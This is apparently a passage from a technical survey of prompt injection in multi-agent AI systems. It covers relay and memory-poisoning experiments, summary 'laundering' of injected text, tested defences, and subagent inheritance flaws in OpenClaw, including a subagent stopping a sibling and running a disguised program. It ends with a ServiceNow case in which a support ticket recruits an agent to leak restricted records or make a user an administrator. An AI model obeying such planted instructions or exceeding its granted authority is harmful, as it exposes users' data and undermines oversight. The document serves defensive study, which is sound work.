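An attacker can try to exploit even a few extra calls permitted for emergencies. Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term branch steering for cases where untrusted data can't add a new path but can determine which permitted path a run takes. If the graph allows a call to the code runner whenever the file reader fails, a false error can still trigger that call. It is safer to permit only emergency calls that do little harm when the emergency is false, such as a call to a second file reader with no more access than the first, and to require a person's approval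 before anything runs code.

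## An injected instruction traced through a relay of agents

The success rates for control-flow hijacking record only how each run ended, so they don't show which agent stopped a failed attack. Suppose the hidden line in the supplier's invoice never leads to an extra payment. The document reader may have left the line out of its report, so the other agents never saw it, or it may have passed the line on and the payments agent refused to act on it. Both runs count as failed attacks. In the second, though, the attacker's request is still in the team's records, and if the company later gives the payments job to a cheaper model, it may lose its only protection without noticing.

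A final success rate can leave out many attacks that got past a defence. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) sorts attack emails by how far each one got. Only 0.72% succeeded completely, but another 46.80% got past the defence without leading to a tool call.

In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) measured the stages separately for teams of two agents. Each injected instruction contained a unique random token, called a canary, and software searched for the canary in everything the agents read, wrote and sent.

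### Four stages in a relay

In the relay test, the first agent reads a web page containing the injected instruction and writes a summary to shared memory. A second agent reads the summary and sends a report by email. The attacker wants the system to send another report to an outside address while still finishing the real task, so that nothing looks wrong to the user. Wang labels each run with the furthest stage the token reached:

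- *Exposed*: a tool returned the token to an agent.
- *Persisted*: the first agent wrote it to memory.
- *Relayed*: the second agent read it there.
- *Executed*: it appeared in an outgoing action, such as an email.

The experiment had 950 runs on five models. Of these, 764 used text: 428 attacks without a defence, 80 attacks with one and 256 clean runs for comparison. The other 186 tested PDF files and audio transcripts. Every text attack reached the first stage, so the models differed only in what happened next. These are the relay results without a defence:

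| Model | Runs | Written to memory | Read by second agent | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All 19 instructions that reached memory got past the second agent and succeeded, so the difference between the models came entirely from what the first agent wrote down.

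In the PDF tests, the final success rate alone would have been misleading. The attack failed in all three runs with two GPT-4o-mini agents and in all three with two Claude Haiku agents, but the token was in shared memory in every GPT-4o-mini run and in none of the Claude runs. When Wang put DeepSeek after GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in all three runs.

### How a summary can clean the record

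The second agent never sees the web page, so it can't follow the instruction if the first agent's summary omits it. The first agent may omit it because it recognises an attack, or because a demand for an email isn't relevant to a summary of the page. Wang didn't determine which. In either case, rewriting can remove an attack, just as it can turn a missing approval into a caveat.

A clean summary protects any agent that reads it. When Claude Haiku wrote for GPT-4o-mini, the token never reached memory in three runs, but all three attacks succeeded when DeepSeek was the writer. Wang therefore recommends using a resistant model wherever agents write to shared memory.

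*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) gave an early demonstration of injected text that spreads by getting each agent to copy it into its own output. On the GPT models of the time, the attack succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the earlier messages than when they all shared the full history. With partial histories, a single agent that fails to copy the instruction can stop it from spreading, as long as later agents can't read the original.

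The summary also has to omit the attack itself, and checking for the token can't confirm that. If the first agent restated the request in its own words and dropped the random token, the software would record the summary as clean. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found a comparable problem with hostile language. They had one agent post hostile messages in a discussion and gave other agents only a running summary of it. The summaries all passed a standard toxicity filter, but the agents' replies scored 0.097 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than replies based on summaries of a neutral discussion. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini and measured tone, not obedience to an instruction, so it shows only that text can pass a filter and still influence the next agent.

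Checking for the token can also overcount successful attacks, since an agent that quotes it while refusing would count as having obeyed. Wang inspected 22 compromised runs by hand and found no such case. But the published counts include 49 successful text attacks without a defence, so the inspection covered fewer than half of them.

A summary can make an injected instruction look as if it came from the user. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested the components that nine open-source coding agents use to summarise their own history, a step called compaction. Five of them first turn the history into a single text, labelling each message with its sender. An attacker can imitate the user's label inside a file, and the summariser then records the attacker's line as something the user said. In 15 runs per agent, this happened 87% to 100% of the time with those five agents and never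 with the other four, which store the sender in a separate data field.

The attack depends on the summariser accurately preserving what look like the user's instructions, which is part of its job. In one of the five agents, the false attribution was just as common after five rounds of summarising as after the first. Dabirsiaghi, who works for the security company Pixee, also tested a provenance check, in which ordinary code compares everything the summary attributes to the user with the user's real messages, which the software still has. The check caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate content.

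### When the second agent inherits a contaminated record

Claude Haiku followed the instruction in two of three runs when GPT-4o-mini had written it to memory. Wang concludes that Claude filters out attacks when it writes to memory but not when it reads from it. But in a separate test in the same paper, the instruction was already in memory when the session began, and the two Claude models read it in 40 runs and never followed it. GPT-4o-mini's wording may have made the instruction look more like a colleague's request, but three runs are too few to tell, since the confidence interval for how often Claude Haiku follows the instruction is 21% to 94%.

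*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses larger samples to address the related question of how often an agent applies a planted rule in a later session once the rule is in its memory. In one example, an imported note gets an agent to name the wrong company as the recipient of a reimbursement. Across four combinations of agent software and model, agents applied such rules in 59% to 76% of cases. On average, in 56% of cases the agent applied the rule, completed the user's task and showed no sign of trouble. The first session explicitly asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention, which may make the planted rule look authorised, so the rates could be lower in ordinary work.

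The Claude results in the relay are also uncertain. With no successes in 20 runs, the true rate for either model could still be as high as 16%, and eight successes in eight runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 68%. Even these ranges may be too narrow, because every run used the same type of task and a temperature of zero, which makes a model's output nearly the same each time, so the 20 runs are closer to one test repeated than to 20 different tests.

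The attacks were also simple, explicit instructions to the agent, which a summariser can easily recognise as out of place. It has much less reason to leave out text that looks like ordinary content, such as the forged records that misled Claude Opus 5 in Wang and Mannby's tests.

### Defences that watch one entry channel

How well a model resisted depended heavily on how the instruction reached it. These are Wang's counts of successful attacks without a defence:

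| Entry channel | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in memory | 12 of 12 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Web page, through the relay | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Result from a web or database tool | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

DeepSeek would have seemed perfectly safe if tested only with planted memory, and defenceless if tested only with tool results. Wang suggests that it is more suspicious of stored memory than of live tool results. That can't be the whole explanation, because the second DeepSeek agent in the relay also read the instruction from memory, and all eight attacks succeeded.

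Wang then tried three defences on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, separately and together. One scanned text for suspicious keywords before an agent saved it to memory. Another used a second model to examine the agents' outgoing tool calls. The third wrapped tool results in markers that identified them as documents. In the relay and tool-result tests, every attack succeeded whichever defences were used.

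Wang's explanation is that each defence monitored a different channel from the one the attack used. That fits the second model, which checked outgoing calls while the attack arrived in incoming results. It doesn't fit the markers, because they surrounded the tool results that contained the instruction and the models still followed it.

The keyword scan's results are even harder to explain. In the relay, the first agent wrote the instruction to memory, which the scan checked, and the attack still succeeded. Yet in the PDF tests, no attack succeeded in 12 runs with the same scan. Perhaps its keywords matched the wording of the PDF attack but not the relay attack, in which case an attacker could evade the scan by choosing different words.

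A statistical detector also had trouble with unfamiliar attacks, doing about as well as guessing when Wang tested it on a type missing from its training data.

Provenance worked better for reconstructing attacks afterwards. Wang compared the words in each outgoing action with everything the agents had read earlier, and correctly traced the injection in all 22 compromised runs examined. Blocking attacks this way would take more precision. In one kind of run, the agent emailed the genuine report to the user's supervisor and another report to the attacker, drawing on the same memory record for both. A rule against using that record would have stopped both emails. The difference was that the attacker's address came from the record, while the supervisor's came from the user, so the check would need to know the source of each part of an action. It would also have to be fast, because GPT-4o-mini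 usually obeyed the instruction in the step right after reading it.

### Four defences against fourteen attack routes

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested more channels at once. Their system analyses financial documents using an orchestrator and five specialist agents, which handle retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They identified 14 attack routes in four groups: the user's input, tool outputs, messages between agents, and manipulation of the orchestrator's decisions (false status reports also do this). They tried 50 injected texts on each route and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role.

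Their four defences work as follows:

- Message signing adds a cryptographic signature and a provenance record to every message between agents. The record lists the agent that wrote the message, the task and any earlier contributors. The recipient sets aside unsigned messages.
- Sanitization is a boundary check on text entering or leaving an agent. It enforces the expected format and length, and a classifier looks for instructions where there should be data.
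- Privilege scoping applies least privilege to each agent's tools, with software outside the model enforcing the limits.
- Anomaly detection compares the traffic between agents with a graph of the expected flow and flags messages that don't fit.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded with each defence. The last column is a calculated average over all 14 routes.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Agent messages | Orchestrator | All routes |
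|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Sanitization | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Privilege scoping | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The averaging method that reproduces their 31.2% gives 3.2% for the combination, and they don't explain the difference. By either figure, the combination did far better than any single defence, because each defence used alone leaves at least one group of attacks with a success rate close to the original.

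Signing cut attacks through agent messages from 31% to 2.8%, which Paul and Nandy attribute to the attacker's inability to forge a signature. This is puzzling because the attacker in their threat model controls only content that the agents read. If a document misleads the retrieval agent, that agent writes the harmful message itself and gives it a valid signature. The signature proves only who sent the message and that nobody has changed it since. Lee and Tiwari tested a simpler version, labelling each message with the agent that sent it. This reduced attack success by only 5% on its own, though it did much better combined with other defences. The 2.8% would make more sense if the test messages had been inserted without a signature, but Paul and Nandy don't describe how the messages entered the system.

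It is also puzzling that sanitization made no difference to attacks through agent messages, since it is supposed to inspect every message between agents. One of those attacks uses very long messages, and the length limit should have stopped at least some of them.

The results also come from older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), and Paul and Nandy report the highest of the three models' rates for each route. They refined their attacks to get past the agents' prompts but not the four defences, so an attacker who adapted to those defences would probably succeed more than 4.2% of the time.

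The defences add only 225 milliseconds of computing time to a workflow with 15 messages. False alarms could be a bigger drawback. The sanitizer's classifier has a false positive rate of 2.3%. If that applies independently to each of the 15 messages, about 30% of harmless workflows would have at least one false alarm.

### Contamination that grows along a chain

Zhaohui Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, followed contamination through a chain of four agents: a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. (Haochuan Kevin Wang, who wrote *Kill-Chain Canaries*, is a different author.) All four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini with separate contexts. The contamination entered only at the planner and included false facts, unwanted instructions and preferences such as always recommending one programming language. Another model judged whether each agent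 had adopted it in its output.

Without any checks, the planner's output was contaminated in 40 of 100 runs, the executor's in 47, the specialist's in 72 and the validator's in 75. All four outputs were contaminated in 39 runs, so the later agents almost never repaired contamination that was visible in the planner's output.

At least 35 other runs ended with a contaminated result even though the judge had found nothing wrong with the planner's output. Something still crossed the first handoff and became visible later. These runs are more worrying for anyone designing a boundary check, because a check that looked only for obvious contamination at that handoff would have let them all through.

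Zhaohui Wang also tested two kinds of check at every handoff:

| Check | Final output contaminated | At least one agent contaminated | All four contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 78% | 39% |
| Comparison with clean references | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Adaptive anomaly detection | 4% | 60% | 0% |

Both checks kept nearly all the contamination out of the final output, but in 60% of runs it still affected an agent along the way. As with the financial reports, the 0% is a best case because the first check compares each output with a reference that the system generated before the contamination.

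A more realistic version asks a separate model call, which hasn't seen the contaminated context, to verify the output. In tests outside the chain, this reduced contamination by 20% to 79% on eight models, with a median of 36.5%. Asking an agent to check its own work in the same context was less reliable. It made no difference on GPT-4o-mini, and on Claude Sonnet 4 contamination rose from 70% to 80%, although with 20 runs per condition that increase could be chance. A checker that has read the attacker's text may be influenced by it in the same way as the agent it is checking.

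### Where current software runs its checks

According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent software, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final output. In a chain of four agents, neither kind of check examines what the agents pass to each other.

In the accounts department, the input check would examine the employee's harmless request to pay an invoice. The attacker's text would enter later, when the document reader opens the file. The output check would examine the final message to the employee, after the payment had gone out.

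OpenAI offers a third kind of check that runs on the tools a developer attaches it to, and recommends placing validation next to any tool that has side effects. For the payments agent, that validation could be the comparison with the purchase order. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one check on the task when the main agent delegates it and another on the subagent's actions before it returns its results.

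A check on the action leaves the bad record in place, as with the missing approval. The developer would need another check on the tool that writes to shared memory to keep the attacker's request out.

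## Subagents that inherit their parent's memory and permissions

In the relay tests, the second agent could read an injected instruction only if the first agent included it in its summary, and some models left it out. That protection disappears if the new agent starts with a copy of everything the first one has read, including the attacker's exact words. The new agent may also receive the tools and credentials needed to carry out the instruction.

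In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) study this kind of handoff in OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for personal agents that people can reach through chat services such as Discord. They call the agent that starts a subagent the parent and the subagent the child. They assume an attacker has already compromised one agent, for example through an email the agent read, and ask how far the damage can spread.

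### Inheritance modes and the rules for a sound system

Cai and colleagues distinguish three inheritance modes. With full inheritance, the child starts with all of the parent's memory, including the conversation so far. With partial inheritance, the parent selects what to pass on. In the third mode, the child inherits nothing and works only from its own instructions.

Child agents also differ in how long they keep a conversation going. A session-based child exchanges messages with the user or its parent over many turns. A task-oriented child starts from prepared instructions, does one job and returns the result.

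The paper sets three rules that a sound system should follow. In these rules, *a* is an agent, *b* is another agent (*a*'s child in the first two rules), *m* is an agent's memory and a₀ is the main agent at the top.

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, full inheritance | m(b) ⊆ m(a) | The child has nothing beyond the parent's memory |
| Memory, partial inheritance | m(b) ⊆ σ(a,b), where σ(a,b) ⊆ m(a) | The child has only what the parent selected |
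| Memory, no inheritance | m(b) ⊆ ∅ | The child has none of the parent's memory |
| Resources | Access(b) ⊆ τ(role of b) | The child can use only the tools on its role's list |
| Termination | Terminate(a,b) ⇒ a may stop agents, and a is b's parent or a = a₀ | Only the direct parent or the main agent may stop an agent |

A child violates the memory rule only if it receives more than its inheritance mode permits. Under full inheritance, a child can therefore receive the attacker's text along with everything else in its parent's memory and still comply with the rule.

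The resource rule compares the child's tools with its role, not with its current task. In the accounts department, a payments agent that can pay any supplier satisfies the rule if its role's list includes every supplier, even when its task is to pay only one. The rule doesn't compare the child's tools with its parent's, so by itself it would let a child hold a tool that the parent lacks.

### Four weaknesses in OpenClaw

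The researchers ran OpenClaw in an isolated container with mostly default settings, but turned on command-line access. They then demonstrated four weaknesses separately.

To show that a child agent inherits its parent's memory without restriction, the researchers gave the main agent a harmless rule to read a particular file and report its contents whenever a message contained a certain keyword. They then had it start a child whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When they sent the child the keyword, it read the file, though nobody had given it the rule directly.

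If every agent passes on a full copy of its memory, an instruction planted in the main agent reaches its children, their children and so on. Cai and colleagues present this as a worst case for session-based children. A task-oriented child gets the planted instruction only if the parent includes it in the child's starting instructions.

The researchers changed the file before sending the keyword, and the child reported the new version. They conclude that inheritance is "live", but the result shows only that the child opened the file itself. In describing the third weakness, they themselves treat the inherited memory as a snapshot taken when the child started.

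The second weakness is the lack of limits on resources, which here means tools. By default, a child received every tool except four for managing sessions. In the demonstration, the researchers told a child to run a program disguised as an audio file, although its initial instructions had nothing to do with running programs. The child ran it and set it to start whenever the user logged in, and OpenClaw didn't intervene. The researchers had enabled the command line themselves, so the demonstration shows that a child receives whatever tools the installation offers, but it doesn't show that a default installation offers the command line.

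The third weakness is that the child's copy of the parent's memory can become outdated. If the parent discovers that an instruction in its memory came from an attacker and removes it, a child that started earlier still has the instruction and may continue to follow it. The same happens if the user corrects a request after the child has started.

In the demonstration, the main agent read a shared file that described a resource as safe, and recorded the resource as verified. Meanwhile, a child changed the file to describe the resource as compromised, but the main agent's record still listed it as verified. This is a real fault, but the outdated information was in the parent's record and came from a shared file, not from inherited memory. The experiment didn't show a child following an instruction that its parent had removed.

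The last weakness is that an agent can stop another agent it has no authority over. In the test, the main agent started two subagents that tracked the price of Bitcoin. The researchers told one subagent to stop the other, and it did so without asking the main agent. An attacker could use this to stop an agent that monitors the others. Cai and colleagues consider this the easiest of the attacks to notice because the stopped agent's work visibly ends.

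The weaknesses are worse in combination because a planted instruction can reach a child agent that has the tools to carry it out, and removing the instruction from the parent doesn't remove it from the child.

### Other models and frameworks

Cai and colleagues repeated the demonstrations with models from five other vendors: MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The weaknesses appeared with all five. The paper gives no success rates or numbers of attempts, so we don't know how often each model fails in these ways.

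Cai and colleagues conclude that changing the model does not meaningfully improve security. This holds for what a child agent receives, because the framework determines that. Whether the child acts on it also depends on the model, as Wang's canary tests showed for instructions already in memory. Several of Cai and colleagues' demonstrations used direct instructions from the researchers, which an agent has more reason to follow than a suspicious line in a web page.

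Two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, are less exposed. They start only task-oriented children, so a planted instruction has to get into the child's starting instructions, and the demonstrated way of stopping a sibling doesn't apply. Neither framework checks a child's tools against its role, although Hermes asks the user to confirm some critical commands. Cai and colleagues attribute the lower exposure to missing features rather than deliberate security design, so a later feature could increase it.

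OpenClaw's later documentation, the *Sub-agent tool reference*, describes narrower defaults. An ordinary child agent starts with a clean context unless its parent requests a copy of the conversation, but a child attached to a chat thread still gets the copy by default. That could explain what happened with the joke-telling child, which ran as a session on Discord. According to the reference, a child at the bottom of the hierarchy also cannot cancel another session's work.

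Child agents still get more tools and broader credentials than many tasks need. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* lists tools that every child loses, but children are limited to a chosen set only if an administrator configures it. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, every child can fall back on the installation's shared credentials, and the framework doesn't yet support fully separate ones.

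Permissions can become outdated too. An OpenClaw child copies the rules on which tools the requester may use. If an administrator later tightens those rules, a running child may keep using the old ones, although other current restrictions still apply to it.

Broad inheritance also occurs outside OpenClaw. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that subagents inherited their parent's permissions.

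### What the proposed defences would restore

Cai and colleagues propose three mechanisms to restore the rules:

| Weakness | Proposed defence | What it would restore |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted memory inheritance | Label parts of memory and pass on only those that the child's role may see | The limit on inherited memory |
| No limits on tools | Register each child's permissions and check every call against them | The limit set by the child's role |
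| Outdated state | Keep a shared log of changes and withdrawals | Current information after the child starts |
| Unauthorized termination | Register the right to stop an agent separately for each target | Control by the parent or main agent |

The paper doesn't test any of these defences. For each demonstration, it explains how the relevant mechanism would have blocked it, which is useful as a design but is little evidence of how well the mechanism would work in practice.

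The parent agent records the child's permissions in the capability registry when the child starts, and nobody can change them afterwards. The parent can't grant any permission it lacks, which closes the gap in the resource rule. Software outside the model checks each action against the registry, so an attacker's text can't make it add a permission.

This works only if every route to an action passes through the check. Li and colleagues found that coding agents often check permissions inside individual tools, so an agent can use the command line to write a file that the file tool blocked. A child with command-line access might likewise stop another agent's process without using the official stop tool, so the registry would have to control the command line as well.

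Cai and colleagues say the unauthorized termination came from the child's reasoning rather than a separate tool call. But a model can't stop a process by reasoning alone. Some software has to carry out the request, and that software should check it first. They propose suspending such requests until the shared parent confirms them.

A more basic problem is that memory labels, which range from public to privileged, mark how sensitive text is, not whether it can be trusted. They are meant to keep sensitive information from children that don't need it. A hostile web page isn't sensitive, so the system could reasonably label its text as public and pass it to every child. To keep an attacker's instruction out, the system also needs to record where text came from, so that it can distinguish trusted text from text that an outsider wrote. Cai and colleagues leave the accuracy of labelling to future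 work.

A revision log would let a child agent check whether its parent had withdrawn a piece of information before relying on it. This helps only after someone has noticed that the information is bad, and withdrawing it might not remove the conclusions and notes that the child had already based on it.

The published formula for the log also leaves out the case they demonstrated. It treats information as valid unless the log contains a later withdrawal, but their fix for the shared file relies on a logged update. A working version would have to treat either a withdrawal or an update as a reason to check again. They suggest building this into the software that saves results, because a model might ignore the log.

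### Delegating authority without letting it grow

A registry still needs a rule for choosing the child's permissions. The simplest form of attenuation gives the child only the permissions that the parent holds and the task needs. If P is the set of permissions an agent holds and N is the set a task needs, then:

P(child) = P(parent) ∩ N(task)

The symbol ∩ means the intersection, or everything that belongs to both sets. Suppose the main agent in the accounts department starts a child to check an invoice against the purchase order and the supplier's contract:

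| Permission | Main agent holds it | Task needs it | Child gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read purchase orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read supplier contracts | No | Yes | No |
| Pay suppliers | Yes | No | No |
| Email staff | Yes | No | No |

The subagent can't read the contract because the main agent doesn't have that permission to pass on. The subagent can report that part of the check as incomplete, and someone with the authority to grant access can decide whether to do so.

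Now suppose a hidden line in the invoice convinces the child to start a subagent of its own and give it permission to pay suppliers. The child asks for permission to read invoices and pay suppliers. The intersection with the child's own permissions contains only the first, so the new subagent can't pay anyone. Repeating the rule gives a sequence in which each set is the same size as the previous one or smaller:

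P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ …

The attack would have a better chance one step earlier, against the main agent. If a false report convinces the main agent that the child needs to make a payment, attenuation can't prevent it, because the main agent has that permission and the intersection therefore allows it.

Passing on only the parent's prohibitions is a weaker safeguard than limiting the child to the intersection of the parent's and child's permissions. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes OpenCode, a coding agent whose children inherit only the parent's deny rules. The parent may lack a permission without having a rule that denies it, so inheriting these rules alone doesn't guarantee that the child has no more authority than the parent.

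Subagents can together spend more than the main agent is allowed to, even if none of them has a higher limit than the main agent. If the main agent may spend $1,840 and gives each of three subagents the same limit, together they could spend $5,520. To prevent this, the system has to divide the amount among the subagents or subtract each payment from a shared total.

The rule also requires a parent to have every permission its children need. An orchestrator that starts a payments agent must have permission to pay, even if it never makes a payment itself. That concentrates authority in an agent that reads reports from all the others. A separate service could avoid this by giving the payments agent a permission that the orchestrator can't use.

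### Tokens that name the user and the agent

OAuth is a widely used protocol for giving software limited access to a user's account without sharing the user's password. In *WG Review*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops Internet standards, gives the example of a photo site that lets a printing service retrieve a user's private pictures. An authorization server issues the printing service a token, which the photo site accepts as proof of permission.

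Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, define a way to trade one token for another. In the accounts department, the payments agent could send the authorization server a token representing the employee and another representing itself. The server checks them and decides whether to issue a new token. The new one might contain these fields:

| Field | Meaning | Value for the invoice |
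|---|---|---|
| sub | On whose behalf the agent acts | The employee |
| act | Who is acting now | The payments agent, with the orchestrator recorded as an earlier actor |
| aud | Where the token is valid | The company's payment system |
| scope | What the token permits | Pay the paper supplier's invoice |
| exp | When the token expires | One minute after issue |

Jones and colleagues call it delegation when a token identifies both the employee and the agent. With impersonation, the token lets the agent act as the employee, and the payment system can't tell them apart. A field called may_act can specify who may act for the employee, so the server can refuse a token exchange by the wrong agent.

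The standard supports attenuation but doesn't require it. It suggests a limited scope and a short lifetime to reduce abuse, and leaves the details to whoever configures the server. Scopes are short text labels whose meaning each service defines, so the payment system would need its own way to enforce "this supplier, up to $1,840".

Withdrawing the original token also doesn't necessarily cancel the new one, because the standard doesn't create a tight link between them. A child could therefore keep its access after its parent had lost it. A token that expires after a minute limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

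If several agents exchange tokens in turn, the new token can list the earlier agents inside its act field. The standard treats this list only as a history. The payment system must base its decision on the current agent and the token's main fields, so it can't refuse a payment because the list includes an untrusted agent.

In the hidden-invoice attack, the document reader might not be listed in the token, because it passed text back to the orchestrator and never needed a token to make a payment. The token records who delegated authority, so it can correctly show that the employee authorized the orchestrator and the payments agent without showing that the request for a second payment came from the invoice.

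### When an agent asks for a token in its own name

An agent can also request a fresh token with its own credentials, using an OAuth method called the client credentials grant. This token identifies the agent but not the employee it is working for, so the payment system can't apply that employee's limits.

Suppose the employee may approve payments of up to $2,000, while the payments agent serves the whole department and may pay up to $50,000. If the reader mistakes $1,840 for $18,400, the agent's own token allows the payment. A token that also named the employee would let the payment system apply the lower limit and refuse the payment.

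The company also has to give the agent enough authority for everyone it serves, so the agent has excess authority whenever it works for someone with fewer rights. That person could trick it into misusing this authority, which is known as the confused deputy problem. The payment system will log that the agent made the payment, but investigators will need another record to find out who requested it.

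An agent can reasonably use its own token for work that is not done for a particular user, such as a scheduled backup. Kasselman (2026) distinguishes authorization that a user delegates from authorization that an agent obtains for itself. Problems arise when an agent uses its own authorization to do a user's work.

### Standards for agent delegation

The IETF has several proposals for agent delegation but no finished standard devoted to it. In *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (2025), Dissanayaka and Senarath argued that ordinary OAuth methods don't fully cover a user's consent to a specific agent with its own identity. They proposed naming the agent in the consent request. Their draft expired in February 2026.

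Another proposal, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), has progressed further. It describes how to use existing standards for agents instead of inventing a new protocol. WIMSE, an IETF working group on the identity of running software, had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version by September 2026. Adoption means that the group is working on the document, not that the IETF has approved it as a standard.

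Longer chains of agents remain a problem. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for someone else across different kinds of token. According to another IETF draft, token exchange doesn't define how to preserve and validate the delegation path over several exchanges. The draft proposes six formats, which differ in how much of the path they reveal and whether a recipient can verify it. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests combining several OAuth extensions to cover both user consent and delegation through more than one agent.

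The standards work is also split between groups. Slides for a proposed IETF group on agent communication assign agent identity to WIMSE and authorization to the OAuth group. This split makes sense technically, but the two sets of standards must be compatible for a company to know which agent is acting, for whom and with what permission.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues). The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference session on the feedback and NIST's next steps.

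### Misuse within the granted scope

Even a well-designed token can't ensure that an agent uses its permission correctly. A payments agent that may pay only the paper supplier, and no more than $1,840, can still pay for paper that never arrived. If the token allows repeated payments, the agent can pay the same invoice twice. Some permissions are also hard to narrow. For example, an agent that needs to run code for its task can also use code to do a great deal of harm.

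Narrowing permissions by itself stopped only a small share of the attacks in Paul and Nandy's tests, and it blocked steps that the agents needed in Xu and colleagues' office tasks.

The formula for attenuation assumes the task's needs are known, but somebody has to decide what they are. A developer can write a fixed list for each role, so that an attacker's text can't influence the decision. But the list has to cover everything the role might need, so it will usually be too broad for a single task. A document reader might need access to every supplier's folder over the course of a year, but to only one file for today's task.

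The parent agent knows more about the current task, but it may have read an attacker's text. In Cai and colleagues' registry, the parent registers the child's permissions according to the child's role. A compromised parent could choose a role that gives the child unnecessary access, up to the limit of the parent's own permissions.

Asking the user has problems too. Cai and colleagues point out that users may lack the security knowledge to judge permission requests and usually can't inspect every intermediate step. An employee who sees a request for "file access" may not know whether the subagent needs one invoice or the whole archive.

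For routine work, a developer could set the broadest permissions each role may have, and ordinary software could narrow them using trusted records, such as the purchase order, before any agent opened the invoice. This is harder for unfamiliar tasks because nobody knows at the start which files or tools the agents will need. A subagent can begin with few permissions and ask for more, but whoever approves the request has to judge a reason that may have come from an attacker's file.

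## Business agents that act on requests from other agents

When a company buys software, the vendor's default settings often determine which agents can ask each other for help and whose permissions they use. ServiceNow sells a platform that companies use to handle IT support and other internal work, and agents in its AI product, Now Assist, can recruit one another. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni reported that a user with almost no permissions could exploit this feature by writing a support ticket.

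### A support ticket that recruits a second agent

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's research chief, put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads and categorises incident tickets. The other can read, create and update records across the platform's task tables.

Costello also created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. As that user, Costello opened a ticket with an instruction in its description to copy in the contents of another ticket that the user wasn't allowed to see. When the administrator had the first agent process the new ticket, the agent read the description and took on the extra task. The platform then found the second agent to help with it. Afterwards, the low-privileged user could read the restricted contents in their own ticket.

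AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection. The attacker never prompts an agent directly, and the injected text sits in a record until someone with more rights asks an agent to read it. In other tests, Costello got an agent to make a malicious user an administrator, and used the platform's email to send information out. All of these were demonstrations, and AppOmni reports no case of real abuse.

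### The settings that allowed it

When one Now Assist agent can't finish a task, a component that ServiceNow calls the Orchestrator searches for another agent that can. Three settings control which agents it can find, and two more affect whether a user gets to approve what they do:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language model supports agent discovery | Yes, for both models on offer | Agents can look for help |
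| Team | Agents on the same channel share one | The ticket agent can reach the record agent |
| Discoverable | On when an administrator publishes the agent | The Orchestrator can select it |
| Tools run without approval | Not given by AppOmni | The attack works only if they do |
| Override that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if one does | Off | Removes approval steps that an administrator had set |

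The discovery defaults are therefore only part of the explanation. Costello writes that the attack succeeds only when the tools run fully autonomously, but doesn't say whether the record agent's tools run that way by default in ServiceNow. That makes it hard to estimate how many customers were exposed.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests and didn't stop the attack.

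### Whose permissions applied

Unless an administrator configures them differently, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the user who started the interaction. In Costello's test, that user was an administrator, so the agent could access the restricted ticket regardless of the permissions of the person who wrote the planted text.

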